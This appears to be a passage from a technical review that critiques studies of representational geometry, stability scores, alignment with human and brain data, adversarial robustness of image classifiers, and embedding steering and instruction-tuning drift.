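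### Corrupted images and partial probes

Raju found no consistent link between a model's feature-split score and its robustness to corrupted images. The partial correlation was +0.26 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the score doesn't measure robustness in general, and it undercuts January's advice about safety-critical uses. The score compares different coordinates for the same undamaged photographs, so it contains no information about where a model would place a blurred photograph.

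Training linear probes on only some of the coordinates is a test much more favourable to the score, since the score uses the same perturbation. For each model and dataset, Raju picked a random half of the coordinates, trained a linear classifier on them and recorded its accuracy on test images. He repeated this 100 times with the same training and test images and took the standard deviation of the accuracies, which measures how much accuracy depends on the choice of half. If the score is useful here, it should correlate negatively with this standard deviation across models.

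| Dataset | Score and probe variability | The same, controlling for LogME | LogME and probe variability, controlling for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.294 | −0.318 | −0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.337 | −0.513 | −0.860 |
| DTD | −0.405 | −0.371 | −0.507 |
| EuroSAT | −0.690 | −0.454 | −0.723 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.117 | −0.352 | −0.713 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.379 | +0.087 | −0.833 |

The raw correlation is weak on Oxford Pets and has the wrong sign on Flowers-102. After controlling for LogME, the correlation is negative and significant on five datasets and indistinguishable from zero on Flowers-102.

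The formula for a partial correlation explains the odd result on Flowers-102. With S for the score, V for the variability and L for LogME,

r(S, V given L) = (r(S, V) − r(S, L)·r(L, V)) / √((1 − r(S, L)²)(1 − r(L, V)²))

The table gives r(S, V) and two partial correlations for each dataset, from which r(S, L) and r(L, V) can be calculated. The figures for the 170 models in the comparison with January come from the same calculation. On Flowers-102, r(S, L) is about −0.39 and r(L, V) is about −0.86. Their product, about +0.34, accounts for nearly all of the raw r(S, V) of +0.379. Stable models had more variable probes on this dataset mainly because those models suited the task less well.

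Flowers-102 may be unusual simply because its sample contained duplicate photographs. Raju drew 5,000 images from each of the larger datasets, "with replacement where the dataset is smaller". The official training portion of Flowers-102 has only 1,020 photographs. If Raju drew from that portion, copies of the same photograph would have been in both the training and test images, and the probes could have relied partly on memorization.

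Task fit clearly correlates more strongly with probe variability than the score does. On CIFAR-10, LogME accounts for about 88% of the variation in the models' ranks for probe variability, and adding the score raises this by about one percentage point. The score adds most on DTD, where LogME accounts for 28% and the score for a further ten points. This is partly because a probe with 99% accuracy has little room to vary. When Raju controlled for average accuracy instead of LogME, the correlation between the score and probe variability was between −0.46 and −0.57 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD and EuroSAT, but not significant on the other two datasets.

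Someone who has labels can train twenty probes on random halves and measure the variability directly. Before labels exist, the score could still serve as a rough warning that results from a subset of coordinates may depend on which coordinates were chosen.

### Training for flat minima

Comparisons among public models can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture or data. Raju therefore trained ResNet-18 from scratch and varied one setting, the radius ρ in sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for weights that still work well after a small change:

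minimise over w the largest value of L(w + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, the method moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that raises the training loss L fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. When the radius ρ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raju trained networks from 15 seeds at each of six radii on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used debiased CKA to compare each network with an ordinarily trained one.

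| Radius | CKA, CIFAR-10 | Feature-split score, CIFAR-10 | CKA, CIFAR-100 | Feature-split score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.949 | 0.831 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| 0.02 | 0.946 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.805 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| 0.10 | 0.933 | 0.872 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| 0.20 | 0.925 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.822 |

Raju interprets this as a dissociation, because CKA falls as the radius grows while the feature-split score doesn't. The CIFAR-100 figures suggest a different interpretation. CKA drops to 0.772 at the smallest radius and then barely changes as the radius grows twentyfold. Over the same range, the between-class share of variance falls steadily from 0.542 to 0.485, so the larger radii do change the networks.

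The value of 1.000 at radius zero comes from comparing a network with itself, while every other value comes from comparing two separate training runs. Raju doesn't report the CKA between two ordinary runs with different seeds, so differences between runs may explain most or all of the drop.

The seed-to-seed values from Li and Ni make this plausible. Their 0.924 on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as the lowest value in the sweep. Their 0.852 on CIFAR-100 is higher than 0.772, but training recipes and versions of CKA can differ enough that this figure can't replace the missing baseline. Raju has already trained 15 ordinary networks on each dataset, and comparing the 105 pairs they form would settle the question without new training. The gradual decline on CIFAR-10 after the first step, from 0.949 to 0.925, is better evidence that the radius itself affects CKA.

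The change in the feature-split score is much more convincing. The score rose by 0.067 at its peak on CIFAR-10, about eight times the standard deviation between ordinary runs, and by 0.018 on CIFAR-100, about six times. Both increases occurred for all 15 seeds. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less, so a training choice can change coordinate stability with little effect on accuracy. The sweep doesn't show whether training changed the arrangement of the points or only the axes.

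### Global geometry and sensitivity to the input

In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested how well geometry predicts a harder skill, recognising how the parts of a scene are put together. They showed 26 pretrained image models a query picture with two coloured shapes, such as a circle to the left of a square, and four candidate pictures. The correct candidate had the same shapes in the same places but in different colours. Two wrong candidates had the shapes swapped, and the third showed one shape twice. The model's choice was the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the query. There were 500 trials, and chance accuracy was 25%.

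None of three measures of geometry correlated significantly with accuracy on this task. The correlation was 0.10 for the participation ratio divided by the number of coordinates, 0.11 for isotropy (the share of variance outside the first principal component), and 0.02 for isotropy among each image's nearest neighbours.

Their alternative measures how the representation responds to small changes in the input. They estimated the singular values σᵢ of the Jacobian, the factors by which the model stretches small changes in different directions, and computed

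effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

Effective rank ranges from 1, for a model that responds to only one direction, to 32, for a model that responds equally to all 32 directions tested. Averaged over 100 photographs, its correlation with accuracy on the shapes task was 0.69. Effective rank and a simpler test of whether a model distinguishes two different scenes together accounted for 78% of the variance in accuracy, or 71% when each model's accuracy was predicted from the other 25 models.

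The contrast between 0.69 and 0.10 depends heavily on three models. Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV are the only ResNet-50 networks in the set, and they have the three highest effective ranks and the three highest accuracies. Without them, Chung and Kim's published results for the other 23 models give a correlation with accuracy of 0.46 for effective rank and 0.48 for the participation ratio, so a simple measure of geometry predicts accuracy just as well among these models. When Chung and Kim measured effective rank on random noise instead of photographs, the correlation was 0.62 for all 26 models, but it is 0.06 without the three ResNets. They controlled for the number of parameters and of output coordinates, but these controls don't account for other differences between the three ResNets and the rest.

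The task is also hard to interpret. A model that could only rule out the picture with a repeated shape and guessed among the rest would be right 33% of the time. Only Barlow Twins (44.6%) and VICReg (43.6%) clearly exceeded this. Eighteen of the 26 models scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so some feature of the wrong candidates must have biased the models towards them. Colour is a likely explanation, because the published procedure requires new colours for the correct candidate but doesn't specify them for every wrong one.

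A test on real photographs gives better support for effective rank. In SugarCrepe, a model has to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one in 7,511 trials. Across 13 versions of CLIP, effective rank correlated with SugarCrepe accuracy at 0.69, and at 0.70 after controlling for architecture and for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test. None of the 13 models is a ResNet, so the correlation can't be due to ResNets. However, Chung and Kim compared effective rank only with ImageNet accuracy here, so we don't know whether the participation ratio would have predicted SugarCrepe accuracy as well.

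Several of the same model families appear in Raju's benchmark, where their ranking is roughly reversed. CLIP and similar models trained on images with text have high feature-split scores, but they were right on only 9% to 14% of the shape trials. The DINOv2 models, which had the lowest average feature-split score of any family on CIFAR-10, were right on 20% to 30%. The best results came from Barlow Twins and VICReg, whose training penalises correlation between output coordinates and so discourages the redundancy that raises a feature-split score. Neither study compares the score with the shapes task directly, but someone choosing among these models by feature-split score would probably pick one of the worst at identifying which shape is on the left.

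## Whether models closer to human and brain data are more robust

A person can recognise a dog in a sketch, in fog or in a photograph with a few altered pixels. Image classifiers often fail on such pictures, so researchers have hoped that models organised more like human vision would also be more robust. This hope combines three separate claims:

- Existing models that match people or brains better are also more robust.
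- Training a model to match people or brains makes it more robust.
- Training a model to be robust makes it match people or brains better.

Across existing models, robustness could correlate with similarity to human and brain data simply because large, well-trained models do well on both. To show that one property causes the other, researchers have to change how they train a model while keeping everything else the same.

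A model's match with people's judgements of ordinary photographs doesn't logically guarantee anything about how it handles altered ones. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every photograph of a test set, and a model matches people's judgements of those photographs perfectly. We then add 1,000 times that pixel's brightness to one of the model's coordinates. The added number is zero for every test photograph, so the distances between them don't change and the match stays perfect. But brightening that pixel slightly would now move a photograph far away from all the others. Comparing the model with people would reveal this weakness only if people had also judged the brightened photographs.

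Researchers test robustness in several ways. In an adversarial attack, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage:

maximise over δ the loss L(x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and ε limits the change to each number in the image. A common limit, 4/255, lets each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical input photograph change by up to four of 255 brightness steps. Other tests use unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, or drawings of familiar objects.

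Most of these tests measure the accuracy of a model's outputs, not the stability of its internal geometry. An attack can change a classifier's answer by pushing an image just across the boundary between two classes, even if the distances between images hardly change. Poor accuracy under attack therefore doesn't prove that the geometry is unstable.

### Comparing existing models

The best-known evidence for a correlation comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They compared 491 image classifiers with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that most classifiers mislabel), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions of objects) and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models, chosen by how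 well their similarities correlated with people's.

| Test | Five best matches | Five closest to average | Five worst matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The best-matched models are clearly the most accurate, but the worst-matched models also beat the average ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this kind of U-shape for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as whether it is closer to a wolf than to an oak. If the student's representation would reverse a fraction q of the answers, each answer conveys

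1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

This is zero when q is 0.5 and 0.53 bits when q is either 0.1 or 0.9, because a student who is wrong 90% of the time can be right 90% of the time by reversing every answer.

I doubt this explains the worst-matched models. A representation unrelated to human judgements would disagree with people about half the time, which puts it at the bottom of the U. To benefit from reversing its answers, a model would have to disagree much more often than that. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested for a U around the average model, whose agreement with people need not be 50%. Differences between architectures are a simpler explanation. All the models in the BEiT family matched people very poorly but were good at few-shot learning.

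The group averages also don't account for overall ability. Sucholutsky and Griffiths did adjust their correlations for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but the correlations in their table use

z² = ((alignment − average alignment) / standard deviation)²

z² is 4 both for a model two standard deviations below the average and for one two standard deviations above it. The correlation of 0.24 between z² and ImageNet-A accuracy therefore shows that models tended to do better if they matched people either unusually well or unusually badly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that the plain correlation, without squaring, was also positive, and that for ImageNet-A it was stronger than 0.24.

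Training data could still explain part of the relationship. In this sample, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet seemed to improve both the models' match with people and their few-shot performance. Adjusting for accuracy on the standard test may not remove every benefit of training on more images.

None of these tests used an adversarial attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked each of 118 models from Brain-Score, a library for scoring models against brain recordings, human behaviour and engineering tasks. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at three strengths up to 1/255.

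The average match with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of 0.36). The average match with human behaviour explained 7% for the weakest attack and had no significant relation with accuracy under the stronger ones. Performance on the engineering tasks explained up to 27%. Some of those tasks measure one kind of robustness, accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images, so it isn't surprising that they predict another kind.

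Results varied widely across the 106 benchmarks behind these averages. Accuracy under attack correlated strongly and positively with how well models predicted the responses of early visual areas to textures, and with how often they classified an object by its shape when its texture suggested another class. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy at the stronger attack levels. Someone could therefore support almost any conclusion by choosing the right benchmark. The 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths also give 318 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no benchmark were related to accuracy under attack.

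A correlation between models' robustness and their match with human behaviour may just reflect ordinary accuracy. In Brain-Score data from *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023), models with higher ImageNet accuracy match human recognition behaviour better, but don't predict early visual responses in monkeys better. Accuracy is therefore a less likely explanation for a correlation between robustness and the match with early visual responses, such as the one that Hoak and colleagues found for textures.

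### Training on human judgements

The strongest evidence that training for alignment can help comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published in *Nature* in November 2025). Unlike the comparisons above, this study measured the same models before and after changing them.

The team started from human judgements about 1,854 objects, collected by showing people three pictures at a time and asking them to pick the odd one out. These judgements were too few to retrain large models, so the team used them to adjust the representation of one strong model, SigLIP-So400m, which then served as a teacher. The adjusted model agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out judgements, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%, and could produce as many artificial judgements as the team needed.

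For three ImageNet pictures, the teacher gives a probability p that each of the three possible pairs is the most similar. The student gives its own probabilities, q, and training minimises

average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term penalises disagreement with the teacher. The second keeps the student's weights, θ, close to their values before this training, θ₀, so the student doesn't lose what it had already learned.

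Every triplet contained two pictures from one broad cluster and one from another, which taught the student models about large divisions such as animals and plants. Before training, one image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. On new human judgements about broad categories, the student models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, where guessing would give 33%.

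The model's score is higher than the 62% agreement among people, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model was scored against the majority answer, while the human figure compares each person with the majority of the others. Individual mistakes lower the human figure but largely cancel out in the majority answer.

To test robustness, the team trained linear probes on the representations before and after alignment. Accuracy rose for every model on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It also rose for every model on four BREEDS datasets, whose training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same category. In a separate test with one labelled example per class, 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset improved.

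The human judgements probably improved results on BREEDS by adding broad categories to the representation. A probe that learns "animal" from some kinds of animal can more easily recognise others if the representation groups all animals together. ImageNet-A is a broader test, but it contains difficult photographs, not altered copies of easy ones, so it can't show how much a photograph's representation changes when the photograph is perturbed.

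The human judgements may not have caused all of the improvement. The students also learned from a large, capable teacher and saw more ImageNet pictures, and either could have improved them. A good control would train the same students on the same triplets, using the teacher's representation from before it was adjusted to human judgements. The team did build an unaligned comparison model, and where the two models disagreed, every participant sided more often with the aligned one. This is good evidence that the method makes models more human-like, but the paper's main results don't give the comparison model's accuracy on ImageNet-A or BREEDS.

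Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that people's judgements contain contradictions and vary across individuals and cultures, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that human intuitions about similarity may be of little use in protein folding and drug design, where a model should match the relevant physical laws instead.

### Training on brain data

In one early attempt to make models robust by copying the brain, researchers simulated the first stage of cortical vision, known as V1, at the front of a network. According to Hoak and colleagues, its designers found that this "VOne" block improved robustness to attacks and to common corruptions such as blur, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

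Hoak and colleagues couldn't include the seven VOne models in their comparison because AutoAttack didn't run on them. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the loss fastest. If part of a network hides or distorts the gradient, the attack fails even though harmful changes may still exist. Hoak and colleagues suggest that this made the VOne models look more robust than they were. This is plausible, but we can't infer how robust the models are from AutoAttack's failure to run. Excluding the VOne models, which were designed to resemble the brain, could also have changed the correlation between brain match and robustness.

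Other researchers train networks directly on recordings of brain activity. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) fitted models to activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, and reported that the models became more robust to adversarial attacks and matched human behaviour better. *Monkey upload* describes earlier studies that trained the first layers of networks to match V1. Most of these studies reported better robustness to attacks and corruptions.

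These are interventions, so they are better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of public models. But an extra training target can make a network smoother whatever the target contains. To test whether the brain data matter, we can train the same network with the recordings shuffled across pictures, so that each picture has the wrong response but the overall distribution of responses stays the same. If robustness improves as much as before, the content of the recordings isn't the cause.

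The usual explanation for the V1 results, that networks become more robust by copying V1's stable responses, is also doubtful. *Monkey upload* points out that V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars, which makes it highly sensitive to slight changes in an image. A network that copied V1 faithfully would copy this sensitivity too, so any gain in robustness must come from something else. *Monkey upload* therefore trains networks to match several stages of the macaque visual system.

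Later stages might not be stable enough either. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that biological vision is robust because its neurons are. It found that neurons in the primate visual system were about as susceptible to adversarial changes as networks trained to resist them. If so, a perfect copy of these neurons would be no more robust than the best artificial networks of the time.

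This doesn't rule out a benefit for ordinary networks, which are much easier to attack than robustly trained ones. It also doesn't mean that monkeys are easy to fool, because an attack that strongly affects one neuron may affect others differently, and later stages that combine many neurons could average out much of the damage. The finding concerns the internal code, while most studies of artificial networks measure accuracy, and the robustness of the code may differ from the robustness of accuracy in brains as well as in models.

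A training method that doesn't copy the brain can also make a model match it more closely. The 2023 study of V2, the area after V1, trained a network layer by layer, matching the difficulty of the task to each layer. The resulting model predicted V2 responses better than any earlier one. Using it as the front end of a deeper classifier significantly improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. The match with V2 and the robustness increased together, but the training method may have caused both.

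### Training for robustness

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer even under attack. Its objective is

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

where f is the network and w its weights. In each step, an attack alters the training images and the network then learns from the altered versions.

Several studies suggest that adversarial training makes networks more like biological vision. Researchers can use a network to design images that should push a person's or a monkey's perception in a chosen direction. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite recent work in which images designed with adversarially trained networks controlled biological neurons more strongly than those designed with ordinary networks. This suggests that robust networks and brains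 respond to some of the same small changes to an image.

Adversarial training could make a network much more stable around each photograph while leaving the distances between its representations of different photographs unlike those in the brain. The training penalises the network if a small change to a photograph of a dog alters the answer, but it doesn't directly constrain whether the network places the dog closer to a wolf or to an oak.

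*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested whether making a network more robust to small perturbations also makes its representations more like the brain's. It compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet models with recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Its measure, decision variable correlation, captures how similar two representations are in the evidence they give, image by image, for one category over another. The robust models were no more similar to the monkey recordings than other models were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks.

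Reznik and colleagues ran a more demanding test with people. They took four robust classifiers and searched for images on which two of them disagreed with high confidence. For example, one model might be sure that an image showed a lion while the other was equally sure that it showed a race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

−log f(A | image) − log g(B | image)

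where f(A | image) is the probability that one classifier gives to class A, and g(B | image) is the probability that the other gives to class B. Using a generator kept the images object-like, so people could usually say which class fitted better. The team made 1,008 images from eight classes and six pairs of models. For each image, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two classes.

On images designed to make them disagree with another model, the four classifiers agreed with people 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

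The design explains part of this contrast. Two models disagree on each image, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four models therefore has to be about 50%, however human-like they are as a group. One model can still score well if the others score lower. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the models, that model reached between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real result therefore shows that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest.

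The team found better evidence of a gap by showing the same images to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, well above chance, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap may overstate the difference on ordinary photographs, because the team had searched for images on which robust networks disagree, but not for images on which people disagree.

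Among the 17 models, accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with human agreement. This is weak evidence against a relation, because with only 17 models a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. All of the models also came from the top of a robustness leaderboard, so they varied less in robustness, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

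All 21 classifiers in the study had undergone adversarial training, so the experiment can't show whether that training brought them closer to people than they would otherwise have been. It does show that robust models can still differ greatly from people. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) that compared robust models with ordinary ones, using handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs. When a robust and an ordinary model classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust model's classification. So adversarial training may well improve the match with human classification while leaving a large gap.

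Whether models closer to human and brain data are more robust may depend on the stage of processing. *MAME* studied metamers, physically different images that look the same to an observer, and adjusted the images using people's responses. It found that models matched people fairly well on higher-level image features but not in low-level processing. A single "human-likeness" score would combine these two levels.

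### Do robust networks resemble one another?

The reference can also be another network. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports this with a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained two ResNets and two VGGs, each with both ordinary and adversarial training and two random seeds. They then measured shared invariances, the extent to which input changes that leave one network's representation unchanged also leave the other's unchanged.

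The ResNets shared many invariances with each other after ordinary training, and networks with different architectures did too after adversarial training. Adversarial training also increased the similarity, in every layer, between a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100. But the similarity was lower when only one of the two networks had adversarial training.

Most work on human and brain data lacks this kind of interventional evidence about internal representations. But part of the effect follows directly from adversarial training, which makes every network insensitive to the same small changes, so the networks are bound to share those invariances. This doesn't establish whether they also represent larger differences between images in similar ways.

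Reznik and colleagues' results suggest that the agreement is limited. On their 1,008 images, two of the 17 additional robust classifiers gave the same answer only 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. Low agreement is expected, since the images were meant to divide robust networks. But the results still show that robust networks haven't converged on a single way of classifying images, even if they ignore many of the same small changes.

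Networks can also become similar by learning from the same teacher. The students that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained had quite different representations at first, but these became much more alike after the students learned from the same artificial judgements. The students also became more accurate on difficult images, but that might have happened if they had all copied a capable teacher with no human data, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the human data caused the improvement.

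Some researchers expect models to become more alike even without a shared teacher. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity share much of their structure. They also discuss a possible link with stability. Some training runs end in a broad region where many different weights work almost equally well. Separate runs could end at different points in the same region and still have representations that a simple linear map can match. A model in such a region would also tolerate small changes to its weights, but this wouldn't make it resistant to changes in its input. Ramidi and Scharp note that small changes to the training procedure might also weaken the match between models.

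The review also describes cases in which a closer match goes with worse performance. These cases concern accuracy on unaltered data, but they matter for anyone hoping to improve a model by training it to match another. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita et al., 2025) found that better-aligned representations tend to perform better when two sources contain the same information, but that alignment often stops correlating with performance as each source contains more information that the other lacks.

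For example, the words "what a great idea" look sincere in a transcript, and only the speaker's tone or expression may reveal the sarcasm. Training that forces the representation of the voice to match that of the text may remove the information a sarcasm detector needs.

*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) tested this by varying the strength of a training term that rewards alignment. On a dataset where most of the useful information was only in the images, a stronger term slightly reduced performance, which recovered a little at the highest strengths. On tasks that required combining both sources, a stronger term generally improved performance. Alignment scores rose steadily in both cases, so a developer could not have told from them alone whether performance was improving.

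## Steering, fine-tuning and reworded inputs in language models

Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour. If cheerful and gloomy sentences lie on opposite sides of a boundary inside the model, pushing the activations towards the cheerful side might make its replies more cheerful without retraining. In the January version of the preprint, Raju claimed that geometric stability predicts which models respond to steering and gives early warning when fine-tuning or damage changes a model. The October version drops the experiments behind these claims and makes no claim about steering. The experiments now appear in a separate paper from April, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), which recommends measuring stability before release, to see whether a model will respond to steering, and again afterwards,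 to see whether its geometry is changing.

### Pushing sentence embeddings across a boundary

The steering experiments used sentence-embedding models, which turn text into vectors but don't write replies. They therefore measure how a push changes a classifier's answers, not how it changes what a model writes. For each embedding model, Raju trained a linear probe to tell classes of sentences apart, rescaled the probe's weights to a vector ŵ of length one, and moved every test embedding e along it:

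e′ = e + αŵ, for α between −2 and 2

The steering effect was the largest drop in the probe's accuracy across all values of α. A large drop counted as success because it meant that many embeddings had crossed the boundary.

The first experiment tested 69 models on artificial sentences with the form "overall, the feature was superb". The other two tested 35 models on standard datasets. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Raju compared the steering effect with the feature-split score, which needs no labels, and with a label-based score:

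label-based score = rank correlation( D(X), D(labels) )

In D(labels), two sentences are at distance 0 if they belong to the same class and at a fixed larger distance if they don't. The table gives the January version's correlations with the steering effect across models.

| | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based score | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| Label-based score, controlling for class separation | 0.665 | 0.764 | 0.620 |
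| Feature-split score | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.354 |
| Feature-split score, controlling for class separation | 0.053 | −0.036 | 0.100 |
| Procrustes match with the labels | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |

The feature-split score did well only on the artificial sentences. Raju suggests that this is because the sentences differ mainly in sentiment, so any consistent geometry a model has will tend to suit the task. Even there, the correlation almost vanished after controlling for class separation. On SST-2, the 95% interval from 35 models is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which allows a moderate relation but not a useful predictor. The MNLI value narrowly passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.037), although the January text describes it as non-significant.

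The April paper raises the label-based correlation on MNLI to 0.974, and Raju summarises the three results as 0.89 to 0.97. The same paper gives the feature-split correlation on MNLI as 0.35 in the text but 0.221 in a table. The correlations after controlling for class separation match January's to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the scores had changed. Some of the MNLI figures are probably out of date.

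### What the label-based score measures

Labels are a reference structure, so correlating a model's distances with them is RSA. The January version describes the label-based score both as this correlation and as a comparison of class averages between random halves of the sentences. The second description can't apply to positive and negative sentences, because two class averages have only one distance between them and a correlation needs several. In April, Raju defines the score by the formula above, which contains no perturbation.

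The result shows that embeddings are easier to push from one class to another when their geometry already matches those classes. This is evidence about reference alignment. If the score had also included a perturbation, it would have been evidence about alignment and stability together, but still not about stability alone.

The April paper defines a score that combines the two. To compute it, Raju fits a direction that separates the classes, refits it on random subsamples of the sentences, and averages the cosine between the original direction and the refitted ones. Correlating this score with steering would be a fair test of whether a stable boundary makes steering easier, but Raju doesn't report that correlation.

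Controlling for class separation doesn't make the label-based score a measure of stability. The two controls, the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, compare variation or distances within classes with those between classes. The label-based score measures much the same thing using ranks. Both controls are imperfect, so any correlation that remains may simply reflect that the label-based score captures separation better. On SST-2, a Procrustes match with the labels predicted steering slightly better than the label-based score did.

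The steering effect also depends on how accurate the probe was to begin with. An embedding's signed distance from the probe's boundary is

m = (w · e + b) / ‖w‖

where w holds the probe's weights and b is its constant term. A push of α changes m to m + α for every sentence. With two classes of equal size, a large enough push puts all the sentences in one class and leaves accuracy at 50%. A probe that starts at 65% can therefore lose only about 15 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% can lose 40. The largest effect on SST-2 was 37.4 points, which requires a starting accuracy of about 87% or more. Raju reports no correlation that controls for starting accuracy, so the near-perfect figures may partly reflect that better probes have more to lose.

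The effect of steering also depends on the size of the push. In the four-item matrix, every item is 2.83 from the boundary between animals and trees, so a push of 2 changes no answers. Every item is 1.41 from the boundary that separates dog and oak from wolf and pine, so the same push cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. In this example, the geometry matches the first grouping better, with a label-based score of 0.87 against 0 for the second, but the first is harder to steer. The relation was the opposite across real models, but if their embeddings differ in length, a push of 2 is much stronger for some models than for others.

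One could also describe the same results as vulnerability in the models with high scores. When the embeddings were moved, accuracy fell least in the models with low scores, so these would have looked the most robust if an attacker had moved the embeddings. Raju, however, writes that models with low scores "will fracture under perturbation".

The MNLI result is also less useful in practice than its correlation suggests. The average label-based score was only 0.02, so the models' distances hardly reflected the classes. Among the most and least steerable models, the effects ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and on average the probe's direction had only 1.3 times the effect of a random one. Only one of the top five models on MNLI belongs to the BGE, E5 or GTE families, which are consistently the easiest to steer according to the April paper. The top two have "nli" in their names, for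 natural language inference, the task that MNLI tests. A developer who wants to steer along a particular distinction may do better with a model trained on it.

Raju computed the scores and the steering effects on separate sets of sentences. In the first experiment, however, the template produces only 512 different sentences and the dataset has 1,000, so many sentences will have appeared in both sets if the split was random. SST-2 and MNLI don't have this problem, so their results are better evidence that the label-based score carries over to new text.

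### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to follow requests. To measure how far it changes a model's geometry, Raju gave the same 200 prompts to the model before and after tuning and computed

drift = 1 − rank correlation( D(base), D(tuned) )

Each D contains the cosine distances between prompts, with each prompt represented by the average of its word vectors in the model's final layer. Drift is therefore one minus the stability under a change of weights defined earlier. Over 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters, drift averaged 25.1%, one minus debiased CKA averaged 12.8%, and the corresponding Procrustes measure averaged 15.0%. The gap between drift and one minus CKA was widest for the two Llama models, at 34.0% and 6.5%. Raju concluded that CKA greatly underestimates the effect of instruction tuning.

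This calculation is RSA between two models, not the feature-split score. In the April version, Raju attributes the larger figures to the feature-split score's sensitivity to rotation, but the distances here come from complete vectors, so rotation can't affect them. The same problem affects the paper's central claim that stability measured without labels fails to predict steering but excels at detecting drift. The steering experiments used the feature-split score and the drift experiments used RSA, so the claim compares two calculations with the same name. Neither version of the paper shows that the feature-split score can detect drift.

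A measure that gives a larger drift percentage isn't necessarily more sensitive, because the measures have different scales. When we compared the four-item matrix with the animals-and-trees reference, RSA gave 0.87, CKA 0.97 and angular Procrustes 0.70. Subtracting each from one gives a "drift" of 13%, 3% and 30%. The RSA figure is more than four times the CKA figure, although both describe the same difference.

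Squaring each of the 23 published CKA scores before subtracting it from one raises the average drift from 12.8% to about 23%, close to the RSA figure, without adding any information. It is more useful to compare which models changed most under each method. The methods' rankings of the 23 pairs in the published table correlate at 0.76, so they mostly agree, but the Llama models are clear exceptions.

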